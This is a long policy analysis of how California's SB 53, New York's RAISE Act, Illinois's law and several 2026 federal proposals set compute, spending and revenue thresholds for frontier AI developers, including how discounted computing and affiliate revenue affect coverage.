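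Veil piercing would be much harder to apply to an independent investor. Model jury instructions from New York Courts note that many cases place a "heavy" burden on the party seeking it. That party must show that the owners had "complete domination" of the company, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Corporate Veil Pierced to Enforce Judgments*. An investor with a minority stake and a cloud contract rarely has that much control. A discount is also not a sign of fraud, since suppliers often give one to win a large customer.

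In bankruptcy, substantive consolidation lets a court pool the assets and debts of related companies and pay their creditors from the pool. A regulator could cite it to argue that a group with thoroughly mixed finances should count as one developer. But that argument doesn't fit an investor that keeps its own accounts and invoices the developer, even at unusually low prices. Consolidation also divides what is left of a failed business, whereas an AI threshold has to apply while the business is operating.

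The integrated-enterprise test, which comes from labour law, treats nominally separate companies as a single employer if they have closely connected operations, common management, central control of labour relations and common ownership. It suits a group that puts its researchers in one subsidiary and its chips in another. An outside investor usually has its own managers and hires its own staff, so the test would not cover a discount it gives a developer.

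### When a discount suggests control

Bank control rules come closest to dealing with a discount. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* expanded the presumptions about when one company has a "controlling influence" over another. The relationships they describe are similar to those between cloud companies and AI developers. The table lists some of the presumptions, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

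| Investor's stake in the company | The Federal Reserve presumes control if |
|---|---|
| At least 5% of a class of voting shares | Business between them makes up at least 10% of the company's revenue or expenses |
| At least 10% of a class of voting shares | That share is at least 5%, or the business is not on market terms |
| At least 15% of a class of voting shares | That share is at least 2% |
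| At least a third of total equity | No further condition |

A company can rebut these presumptions. Under the rules, an investor with less than 5% of every class of voting shares also generally cannot be found to have control.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year, including $300 million on computing from an investor that holds 6% of the developer's voting shares. The computing is 15% of the developer's expenses, so the Federal Reserve would presume control. If the investor halves the price, the developer pays $150 million for computing out of $1.85 billion in total expenses, or about 8%, and the presumption no longer applies. A larger discount therefore makes the relationship look less important.

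The rule on market terms corrects this for investors with at least 10% of the votes. If such an investor supplies computing at an unusually low price, the discount itself supports a presumption of control. Applying the rule would still require showing that the price wasn't normal for a customer of that size, and the FTC staff's report on cloud partnerships left that unclear.

Cloud companies could also avoid the presumptions by taking non-voting shares. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic, which cannot exceed 12%, would meet neither the voting tests nor the test based on a third of total equity, however cheaply Amazon sold computing to Anthropic.

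Finding that an investor controls a developer would also have a far larger effect than adding back a discount. If the law then counted both companies' R&D, even a small developer could pass $1 billion because of its investor's unrelated AI projects. When the discount comes from an independent investor, valuing the computing at market prices and treating the companies separately is simpler. Rules that combine companies' spending are more useful when one owner has split a single business into several companies.

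### California's doubts about size and cost

A working group that Governor Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI published its final report on 17 June 2025, five days after the New York Senate's vote. The group was sceptical of thresholds based on general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Small companies can build influential models, and the group gave DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by some ordinary business measures. A test based on size could also cover a huge company that worked in another industry and was only experimenting with AI.

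The criticism about companies in other industries doesn't apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which counts only spending on advanced AI. The criticism about small developers is harder to answer, because a company that learns cheaply from its rivals can build a capable model without spending $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies.

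The working group had doubts about cost too. It advised against using training compute alone and thought the measure might work best as an easy first filter, to find developers that needed closer examination. Still, it thought training compute was possibly the best cost measure, because amounts of money and data are difficult to compare across developers. Discounts and free computing make the comparison harder.

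The group also asked whether outsiders could check a measurement. It warned that many companies might do nothing if they could decide for themselves whether a law applied, and cited experience with an earlier AI policy in New York. The RAISE Act had this weakness because the developer assessed its own compute cost. A spending test could rely on audited accounts, but those wouldn't necessarily show the market value of computing the developer received for free.

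The group generally advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. If they want to protect start-ups, a limit based on staff or revenue may be suitable. If they are worried about misuse, tests of what a model can do are more relevant, although the group acknowledged that these tests were not yet reliable enough to settle every case. A spending threshold fits best when the aim is to regulate companies that can afford the work.

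### Anthropic's spending trigger

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, did include a spending trigger. It gave two examples of thresholds: annual revenue of about $100 million, or R&D or capital expenditure of about $1 billion a year. Anthropic had discussed these figures internally and invited start-ups to comment on them.

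Including capital expenditure would help capture developers that own their hardware, because buying $1.2 billion of chips in one year would cross the threshold. It would not capture free computing, which is neither an equipment purchase nor, if only payments count, R&D spending. The revenue alternative could still cover an established developer that received all its computing from an investor.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the following June, kept the $1 billion threshold for AI R&D but excluded capital expenditure, and raised the alternative threshold to $500 million in AI revenue. The developer also had to train models using more than 10^25 FLOP. The scope provisions still had no rule for valuing free computing. A developer with $300 million of AI revenue, $400 million of cash R&D and $700 million worth of free computing would be covered only if the free computing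 counted as spending.

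## September 2025 to July 2026: the states choose revenue

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law has no rule for pricing compute. It classifies developers by training compute and revenue, using two thresholds that New York and Illinois adopted in 2026. In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training one and whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

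A revenue threshold avoids most of the problems with discounts, because a start-up's revenue is the same whether it gets its computing for free or pays full price. But regulators now have to decide whose revenue to count and what counts as revenue.

### From $100 million to $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had only a compute test. The bill applied to anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). At one point the analysis mistakenly refers to 10^26 operations per second, which measures speed rather than total compute.

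The committee was concerned that the bill would burden smaller start-ups, and the governor's working group had recommended using compute only as a first filter. Senator Wiener therefore agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had suggested that month. The same amendments appear to delete a finding that the 10^26 FLOP threshold captured "only highly resourced developers", which, if true, would have meant that the revenue test excluded hardly anyone.

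An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) shows that the revenue figure had risen to $500 million by 5 September. The bill's structure had also changed. In July, a company had duties as a developer only if it met both tests, whereas the final law gives every frontier developer some duties and large ones many more.

| Annual revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | July 2025 amendments | Final law |
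|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $200 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties |

The July version would also have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The attorney general would have had to consider whether outsiders could verify a developer's status, and could not have added developers with fewer resources without a new law. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only advises the legislature on the definition. The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so over time it will cover companies that are smaller in real terms.

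### New York and Illinois adopt the same test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which used a test based on compute costs, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of California's text. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

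The amended act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the market-price rule and the $5 million test for distilled models. It now defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 FLOP. Computing obtained through gifts or credits counts the same as rented computing, so it no longer matters whether the developer "spent" money on it. The count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas the old cost test covered only the final training run.

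Under the old text, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model became responsible for it, regardless of its own spending. The new definition covers only those who train models, so a company that buys a finished model and does no training appears to have no duties as a frontier developer.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. The $500 million revenue threshold therefore matters well beyond these states.

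### Which duties depend on revenue

All three laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The table shows who has the main duties.

| Duty | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | All three |
| Report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | All frontier developers | California within 15 days, New York and Illinois within 72 hours |
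| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All three |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers | California and Illinois |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | All three, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | Large only | All three |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | Large only | All three |
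| File ownership details and share the cost of oversight | Large only | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | Illinois from 2028 |

The lighter duties take little work. For example, a developer can meet the publication duty with the model card it would probably release anyway. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of SB 53's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

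Even the lighter duties may be hard to enforce against a smaller developer. New York's main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers. The pre-enactment text of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, had the same wording, and California's penalties are also limited to large developers. A company with $400 million of revenue must report a serious incident, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. A state might still be able to use other laws, such as those against deceptive business practices.

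The Illinois audit doesn't help identify large developers either. The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the act's safety requirements, so a company that wrongly puts its revenue below $500 million would never hire an auditor.

### The case for revenue

Revenue is easier to check than compute costs. Companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities, and outside auditors examine the accounts of listed companies. Nobody has to find an average price for an H100 or decide which failed experiments belong to which model. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a developer can know in January whether it is over the threshold and plan for the year.

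Appenzeller and Perault also argue that revenue is a better sign than training costs of whether a company can afford to comply. High training costs may only show that a start-up has investors, while a company with high revenue has customers and can probably pay for lawyers and auditors. A revenue test therefore lets a young company compete in building models before it has to comply with the heavier rules.

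They acknowledge that revenue can mislead too, because a company with substantial sales may spend all of the money on training, so the level of the threshold matters. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million cutoff for covering many start-ups, and say a Texas proposal with a $100 billion cutoff would still separate start-ups from larger companies. The three states chose $500 million, which is 100 times the Colorado figure and 1/200 of the Texas figure.

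The argument is persuasive for duties whose main burden is paperwork, but weaker for duties that exist because a model may be dangerous, since a model's abilities don't depend on how many people have paid to use it.

### A large model and no sales

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold. At the earlier price of $3.38 per GPU-hour, the computing is worth about $1.2 billion. If the laboratory has no sales and no affiliates, it has only the lighter duties, and spending ten times as much on computing would not change this. SB 1047's market-price test would easily have covered it, and a test based on $1 billion of R&D spending would also have covered it.

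The gap is most serious for models that a developer uses only internally. A laboratory might use an unreleased model to write code or design the next model without earning any revenue from that use. Only large frontier developers must submit summaries of risks from internal use to the state, so a laboratory that uses its models only internally could earn too little to be covered by the rule most relevant to it.

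The test also lags behind revenue growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Its most capable model could be on the market for most of a year before the heavier duties apply.

SB 53's findings, as of July 2025, acknowledged part of this problem. They said that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be needed. The final law's lighter tier at least requires such companies to report incidents, which could help lawmakers decide when to add that legislation.

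### Who counts as an affiliate

The laws limit the gap by adding the revenue of affiliates. All three define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. A regulator could apply the definition in five steps:

1. Identify the developer that trained the frontier model.
2. Find everyone who controls the developer, including through a chain of holding companies.
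3. Find every company the developer controls.
4. Find every other company under the same controlling owner.
5. Add up their gross revenues for the preceding calendar year and compare the total with $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the California text reproduced by Counsel Stack both use "control" to define an affiliate, but neither defines the word. Courts might look to the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, which defines an affiliate in almost the same words. Under that rule, control is the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, a contract or other means. A shareholder can therefore have control with less than half of the votes, but a large investment alone isn't enough.

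The simplest case is a subsidiary of a large group, such as Google DeepMind. The revenue of its parent, Alphabet, counts in full even if DeepMind sells nothing to outsiders. The internal transfers that made compute costs so hard to value don't affect the result, whether Alphabet gives DeepMind chips for free or charges ten times the market price.

The rule also covers xAI. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100 GPU-hours, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, which is well above the compute threshold. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so the billions of dollars a year that SpaceX earns from rockets and satellite internet count too. The laws don't specify whether a company must already have been an affiliate when it earned the revenue, but this probably doesn't matter for xAI, because Elon Musk appears to have controlled both companies before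 the merger. xAI had also owned the social network X since March 2025, and X's revenue, by outside estimates, is more than $2 billion a year.

### Large investors without control

Whether one company controls another can depend on how the law defines control, as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows. In March 2025, after reviewing the partnership, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to de facto (practical) control. UK merger law treats material influence as the lowest of three levels of control. The CMA considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing, which had recently fallen.

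If an American court required the power to direct management, the CMA's finding would suggest that Microsoft was not an affiliate, but if material influence were enough, all of Microsoft's revenue would count. The CMA applied a different law, so its decision wouldn't bind a court in California. The question makes no practical difference for OpenAI, whose own revenue is far above $500 million.

If a laboratory has $50 million of sales and a large technology company holds 30% of its shares, the laboratory's total revenue is $50 million unless the shareholder controls it, in which case the total could be hundreds of billions. There is no intermediate result, and none of the laws presumes control from a certain stake or amount of business, as bank regulation does. A cloud company could supply all of the laboratory's computing at a deep discount without having its own revenue counted, as long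 as it didn't direct the laboratory's management.

New York and Illinois require privately held large frontier developers to list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. Only large frontier developers have to file this list, so the state receives it after a developer has classified itself as large. A laboratory that doesn't count its main investor as an affiliate, and so doesn't classify itself as large, doesn't have to name that investor.

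### A parent in another trade

DeepSeek's money comes from High-Flyer, a hedge fund business. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies and appears to control both, so they are probably affiliates. The laws count all of an affiliate's revenue, whatever its source, so High-Flyer's revenue would probably count toward DeepSeek's total. But a fund manager's revenue can change sharply from year to year.

Suppose an investment manager runs $10 billion in client funds and charges 1% a year plus 20% of any profit. If the funds return 10%, the manager earns $100 million in fixed fees and $200 million from profits, or $300 million in total. If they return 30%, it earns $700 million. A laboratory owned by this manager would become a large frontier developer after a good year in the markets and might stop being one after a bad year, even if its models and computing stayed the same.

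It is also unclear whether profits from trading the manager's own money count as gross revenue. If the manager controls its funds, the funds may be affiliates too, and their investment gains might then count.

None of this affects DeepSeek yet, judging by the figures it published for V3. The model's compute is too far below the threshold to make DeepSeek even a small frontier developer.

### What counts as gross revenue

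None of the three laws defines gross revenue. New York's Department of Financial Services could define the term, since the act gives the department's new AI office the power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives the agency responsible for it no such broad power. Until someone settles the definition, developers with revenue close to $500 million have several ways to reach a lower figure.

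Sales within a group are one example. Suppose a parent company sells $400 million of goods to the public, and its AI subsidiary has no outside customers but charges the parent $150 million to use its models. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. The group's consolidated accounts would show only $400 million, because they exclude sales between members. The laws refer to what a developer and its affiliates "collectively had", which could support either method. If the states simply add the figures, the group can cut the internal charge to $90 million and reduce its total to $490 million. Using consolidated accounts would prevent this and is probably the better reading, since moving money within a group doesn't make the group richer.

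Sales through a cloud partner can also produce two different revenue figures. Suppose customers pay $600 million to use a laboratory's models on a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps 20%. Under US accounting rules, the laboratory reports the full $600 million if it controls the service before the customer receives it. If the cloud company is the seller, the laboratory reports only the $480 million it receives. "Gross" probably means that a developer can't deduct its expenses, but it doesn't determine which company made the sale. Two laboratories with the same customers and income could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their contracts differ.

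Discounted computing affects a laboratory's revenue more directly when its investor is also a customer. A laboratory might earn $350 million from ordinary customers and let its cloud investor use its models without charge. In return, the investor takes $200 million off the laboratory's computing bill. The laboratory's revenue is $350 million if it treats this as a discount, or $550 million if it treats it as a sale paid for in computing.

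Accounting rules generally require a company to value non-cash payments it receives, so a careful auditor might add the $200 million back. But the auditor would first have to recognise the discount as a payment, which could be difficult if the companies put the two sides of the deal in separate contracts. A discount leaves revenue unchanged only if the developer gives nothing in return for it.

Revenue can also be inflated. An investor might put $300 million into a laboratory, which then receives the same money back as payment for its models. The laboratory's revenue rises by $300 million, although no outside customer has bought anything. Laboratories usually have a reason not to understate revenue, because they want to report high figures to investors, especially just before a funding round or a stock market listing.

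Nonprofit laboratories may reach the revenue threshold more easily than companies, because US accounting rules generally treat donations to a nonprofit as revenue, including many gifts in kind. A nonprofit that received $600 million of free computing might have to report it as revenue and could pass the threshold. A company that received the same computing in return for shares would report no revenue from it, because issuing shares isn't a sale. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this difference. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities for academic research, along with the state's Empire AI research consortium. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions.

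### Developers on each side of the line

Few of today's leading developers are close enough to $500 million in revenue for these disputes to matter. The table shows where developers probably stand in 2026, when the test uses 2025 revenue. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so the compute column is partly guesswork.

| Developer | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates? | Likely status |
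|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Very likely | Yes, hundreds of billions | Large |
| Meta | Likely | Yes, well over $100 billion | Large |
| OpenAI | Very likely | Yes, billions | Large |
| Anthropic | Very likely | Yes, billions | Large |
| xAI | Yes, on outside estimates | Yes, through SpaceX and X | Large |
| DeepSeek | No, on V3's published figures | Uncertain, depends on High-Flyer | Not covered |
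| MiniMax and Z.ai | Probably not, on the estimates for 2024 and 2025 | Probably not | Not covered |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably not | Lighter duties at most |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a company that a revenue test can miss. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to work on advanced AI without pressure to sell products. By spring 2025, it had raised about $3 billion, and press reports named Alphabet as an investor and chip supplier. If Alphabet doesn't control the company, the revenue test counts only the company's own sales, however many chips Alphabet supplies.

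## Since June 2026: competing tests in Congress

While the states settled on revenue, members of Congress and outside groups tried other combinations of tests. Four federal proposals appeared between June and August 2026, and each measures size differently.

| Proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June) | Developer of a frontier model | Revenue above $500 million a year |
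| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July) | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million a year in gross revenue from such technology, with affiliates |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, with affiliates: gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework (August) | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year |

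Only the Kill Switch Act values computing at market prices. The FRONTIER Act and the August framework count what a developer spends, so a discount can bring the developer below their thresholds.

### A price set by the Secretary

Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

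The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States". Credits, discounts and internal transfers therefore make no difference, as under SB 1047. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and let each developer assess the price. The House bill has no FLOP threshold, and the Secretary determines the price, so every developer would presumably use the same one.

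The table shows how much depends on that price for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 35 million GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed. The prices come from the discussion of SB 1047.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49, low marketplace offer | $52 million | No | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| $2.82, SemiAnalysis index, April | $98 million | No | 5.1 × 10^25 |
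| $3.38, median on-demand price, August | $117 million | Yes | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| $7.50, large cloud company, illustrative | $260 million | Yes | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The bill covers the run if the Secretary sets a price above about $2.88. At Narahari's more recent price of $1.73 for the cheapest marketplace, the run costs $60 million. The Secretary could defend a price on either side of $2.88, using long-term contract rates to spare smaller developers or the largest cloud companies' list prices to cover more models.

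At all four prices, the threshold is below the 10^26 FLOP in the state laws. The Kill Switch Act could therefore cover models that California, New York and Illinois leave out.

The bill has no timetable for setting the price and doesn't tie it to the start of training. If the Secretary chose $2.50 one year and $3.38 the next, the cost of the same run would rise from $87 million to $117 million, and a finished model could come under the law without any further training. The Secretary doesn't have to publish a price in advance, so a developer planning a run of this size might have to guess the price.

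The Secretary must update the definitions of covered technology and covered entity by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In doing so, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, national security and what the systems can do. This power appears to extend to the $100 million and $500 million figures, which the Secretary could raise or lower.

### Whether experiments count

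Lieu's bill covers a system "developed utilizing" enough computing, and development is normally a broader term than training. Unlike New York's 2025 bill, it doesn't count only the final training run, but it doesn't mention experiments, failed runs or synthetic data.

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a final run and $80 million on experiments for the same system, both at market prices. The system exceeds the threshold only if the experiments count. The bill's wording suggests they do, since the developer used them to develop the system. The wording is less clear about experiments that serve several systems, because the bill has no rule for dividing their cost. The Secretary could add one in the annual update.

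### Revenue from such technology

To be a covered entity, a company must operate a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, and make the technology available to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The state laws count all of a group's revenue, whatever its source. Under Lieu's bill, SpaceX's income from rocket launches would not count towards xAI's total, and High-Flyer's investment fees would not count towards DeepSeek's.

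The difference matters most for a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and uses AI models inside its own products. Suppose such a company earns $100 million from selling access to a covered model. It also uses the model in an advertising business with $100 billion of revenue, and the model raises that revenue by 1%. Its revenue from the technology could be:

- $100 million, if only direct sales count;
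- $1.1 billion, if the extra advertising revenue counts too;
- more than $100 billion, if all revenue from products that use the model counts.

The bill doesn't specify which method to use. The company would be covered under the second and third methods but not the first. The second would be hard to audit because someone would have to estimate what the company would have earned without the model. If smaller models choose the advertisements, their contribution doesn't count, because each system has to meet the $100 million computing test on its own.

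The Secretary's price therefore also affects the revenue test. A laboratory might earn $300 million a year from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and another $300 million from one trained with 3 × 10^26. At $3.38 an hour, both models are covered technology and the laboratory has $600 million of relevant revenue. At $1.49, only the second is, so relevant revenue falls to $300 million and the laboratory has no duties for either model.

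The bill doesn't cover a laboratory that earns no revenue from the technology and doesn't offer it to anyone else, however much the laboratory spends. Safe Superintelligence would fall outside the bill for as long as it kept its models to itself. But once a company qualifies through one product, its unreleased models can also count as covered technology, because a system doesn't have to be on sale to meet the computing test.

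The bill also applies to companies that operate models, even ones they didn't train. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could qualify based on its income from that model. A developer that only publishes its model's weights for others to run probably wouldn't qualify, because it neither operates the model nor earns hosting revenue.

### From revenue to spending in seven weeks

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft for public comment that initially used the states' revenue figure (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With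 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) specifies that the figure is annual. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside auditor. As under the state laws, a laboratory without revenue would avoid both duties.

On 23 July, the same two members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which turns one part of the draft into a bill and reduces revenue to a secondary test. The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below.

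| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly compliance audit, register with the government |
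| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed organisation for continuing assessment of its safety measures |

The revenue and spending totals include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, so $1 billion averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. A developer's status can change on the first day of any month, which largely removes the delay in the state laws.

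The new test covers different companies from the June draft. A developer with annual revenue of $200 million and annual development spending of $600 million is below the draft's threshold but is a large frontier developer under the bill. One with annual revenue of $2 billion and annual development spending of $200 million is above the draft's threshold but below the bill's.

### Paid or incurred

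The FRONTIER Act defines AI development spending as "amounts paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Salaries and experiments count, so nobody has to identify a final training run. Spending on security and evaluation counts too, whereas Casper and colleagues would leave out work done only to reduce risks to society. A developer just short of the bill's $1 billion threshold could cross it by spending more on protection against theft.

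The bill does not require discounted or free computing to be counted at its market price. Suppose a developer uses computing worth $1.2 billion at market prices over 36 months and pays $300 million for staff and data. If it pays full price for the computing, it has spent $1.5 billion and qualifies as a large frontier developer. If it gets a 50% discount on the computing, it has spent $900 million and does not qualify, even if it trains the same models. If an independent company supplies the computing for free, the total falls to $300 million.

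Credits that an investor gives in return for shares arguably count as a cost "incurred", for the same reason as under New York's 2025 bill. The definition disregards how a company treats an amount for financial reporting or tax, so the developer's accounts wouldn't settle whether the credits count.

That clause does settle a question about owned hardware that Ball and Ramakrishnan left open. If a company buys $1.2 billion of chips solely for AI development, the whole amount counts when the company incurs the cost. Depreciation over four years would have added only $900 million in the same 36 months, too little to reach the threshold. But the purchase drops out of the total after three years. A developer could then still be training large models on those chips while counting only its current costs, such as electricity and staff.

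Internal transfers should matter less, because the bill counts the combined spending of the developer and its affiliates. If a parent buys chips and lends them to its subsidiary for free, the parent's purchase still counts. But the bill defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws also cover direct control. Read literally, the definition includes a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well read the clause more broadly.

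The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider factors including better algorithms, though these are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold.

A laboratory with no sales can spend $5 billion without becoming a large frontier developer, because it never reaches $50 million of revenue. The bill's emergency power would still cover it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's training or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill gives the government no such power over a laboratory without customers.

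### A spending test without revenue

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would drop revenue as a criterion. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million in total on training AI models over the past year. Its safety standards would apply to models that developers use only internally, and it does not exempt laboratories without customers.

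The spending test adds little for a developer that pays market rates, because even at $1.49 an hour a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $103 million. The test matters more for a developer that trained a frontier model two years ago and has since cut back. If that developer spent only $60 million on training in the past year, the framework no longer covers it. New York's 2025 bill added up spending without a time limit.

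ARI's scope clause doesn't define "spent" or explain how to value free computing. A laboratory whose investor supplies all its chips could therefore argue that it has spent nothing on them. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities, but it doesn't propose a similar review of the spending figure.

The next table compares four hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its sales, if any, are of access to that model. Each uses computing worth $500 million a year at market prices, mostly for training, and pays $50 million a year for staff and data. All these figures have been the same for three years. Any free computing comes from an independent company and doesn't count as spending.

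| Developer | Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act draft, large developer | FRONTIER Act, large developer | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays full price, no sales | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pays full price, $200 million of sales a year | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free computing, $200 million of sales a year | No | No | No | No |
| Free computing, $600 million of sales a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |

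The second and third developers differ only in who pays for the chips, yet two of the proposals cover the second and none covers the third. A laboratory with free computing and no sales would also fall outside all four tests, although the FRONTIER Act's lighter duties and emergency power would still apply.

### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

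David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had the opposite complaint. He objected to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

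Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

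The prices support part of his argument. At $3.38 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $23 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while 10^27 FLOP costs about $2.3 billion. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would add almost 9% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1% to the larger one. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration at today's prices, since few companies train their own models at this scale. The claim would become more plausible if computing got much cheaper and the threshold stayed the same.

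Two arguments also support the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, a 10^25 FLOP run in about two and a half years will produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The EU also already uses 10^25, so developers that offer such models in Europe have to meet similar duties.

Sacks's objection would be much weaker if the October draft also had a money test. Anthropic's June 2026 framework combined a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with either $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI R&D spending, which would leave out nearly all start-ups. Press accounts of the draft focus on the compute threshold and the power to block models, and it is unclear whether the draft kept either money test.

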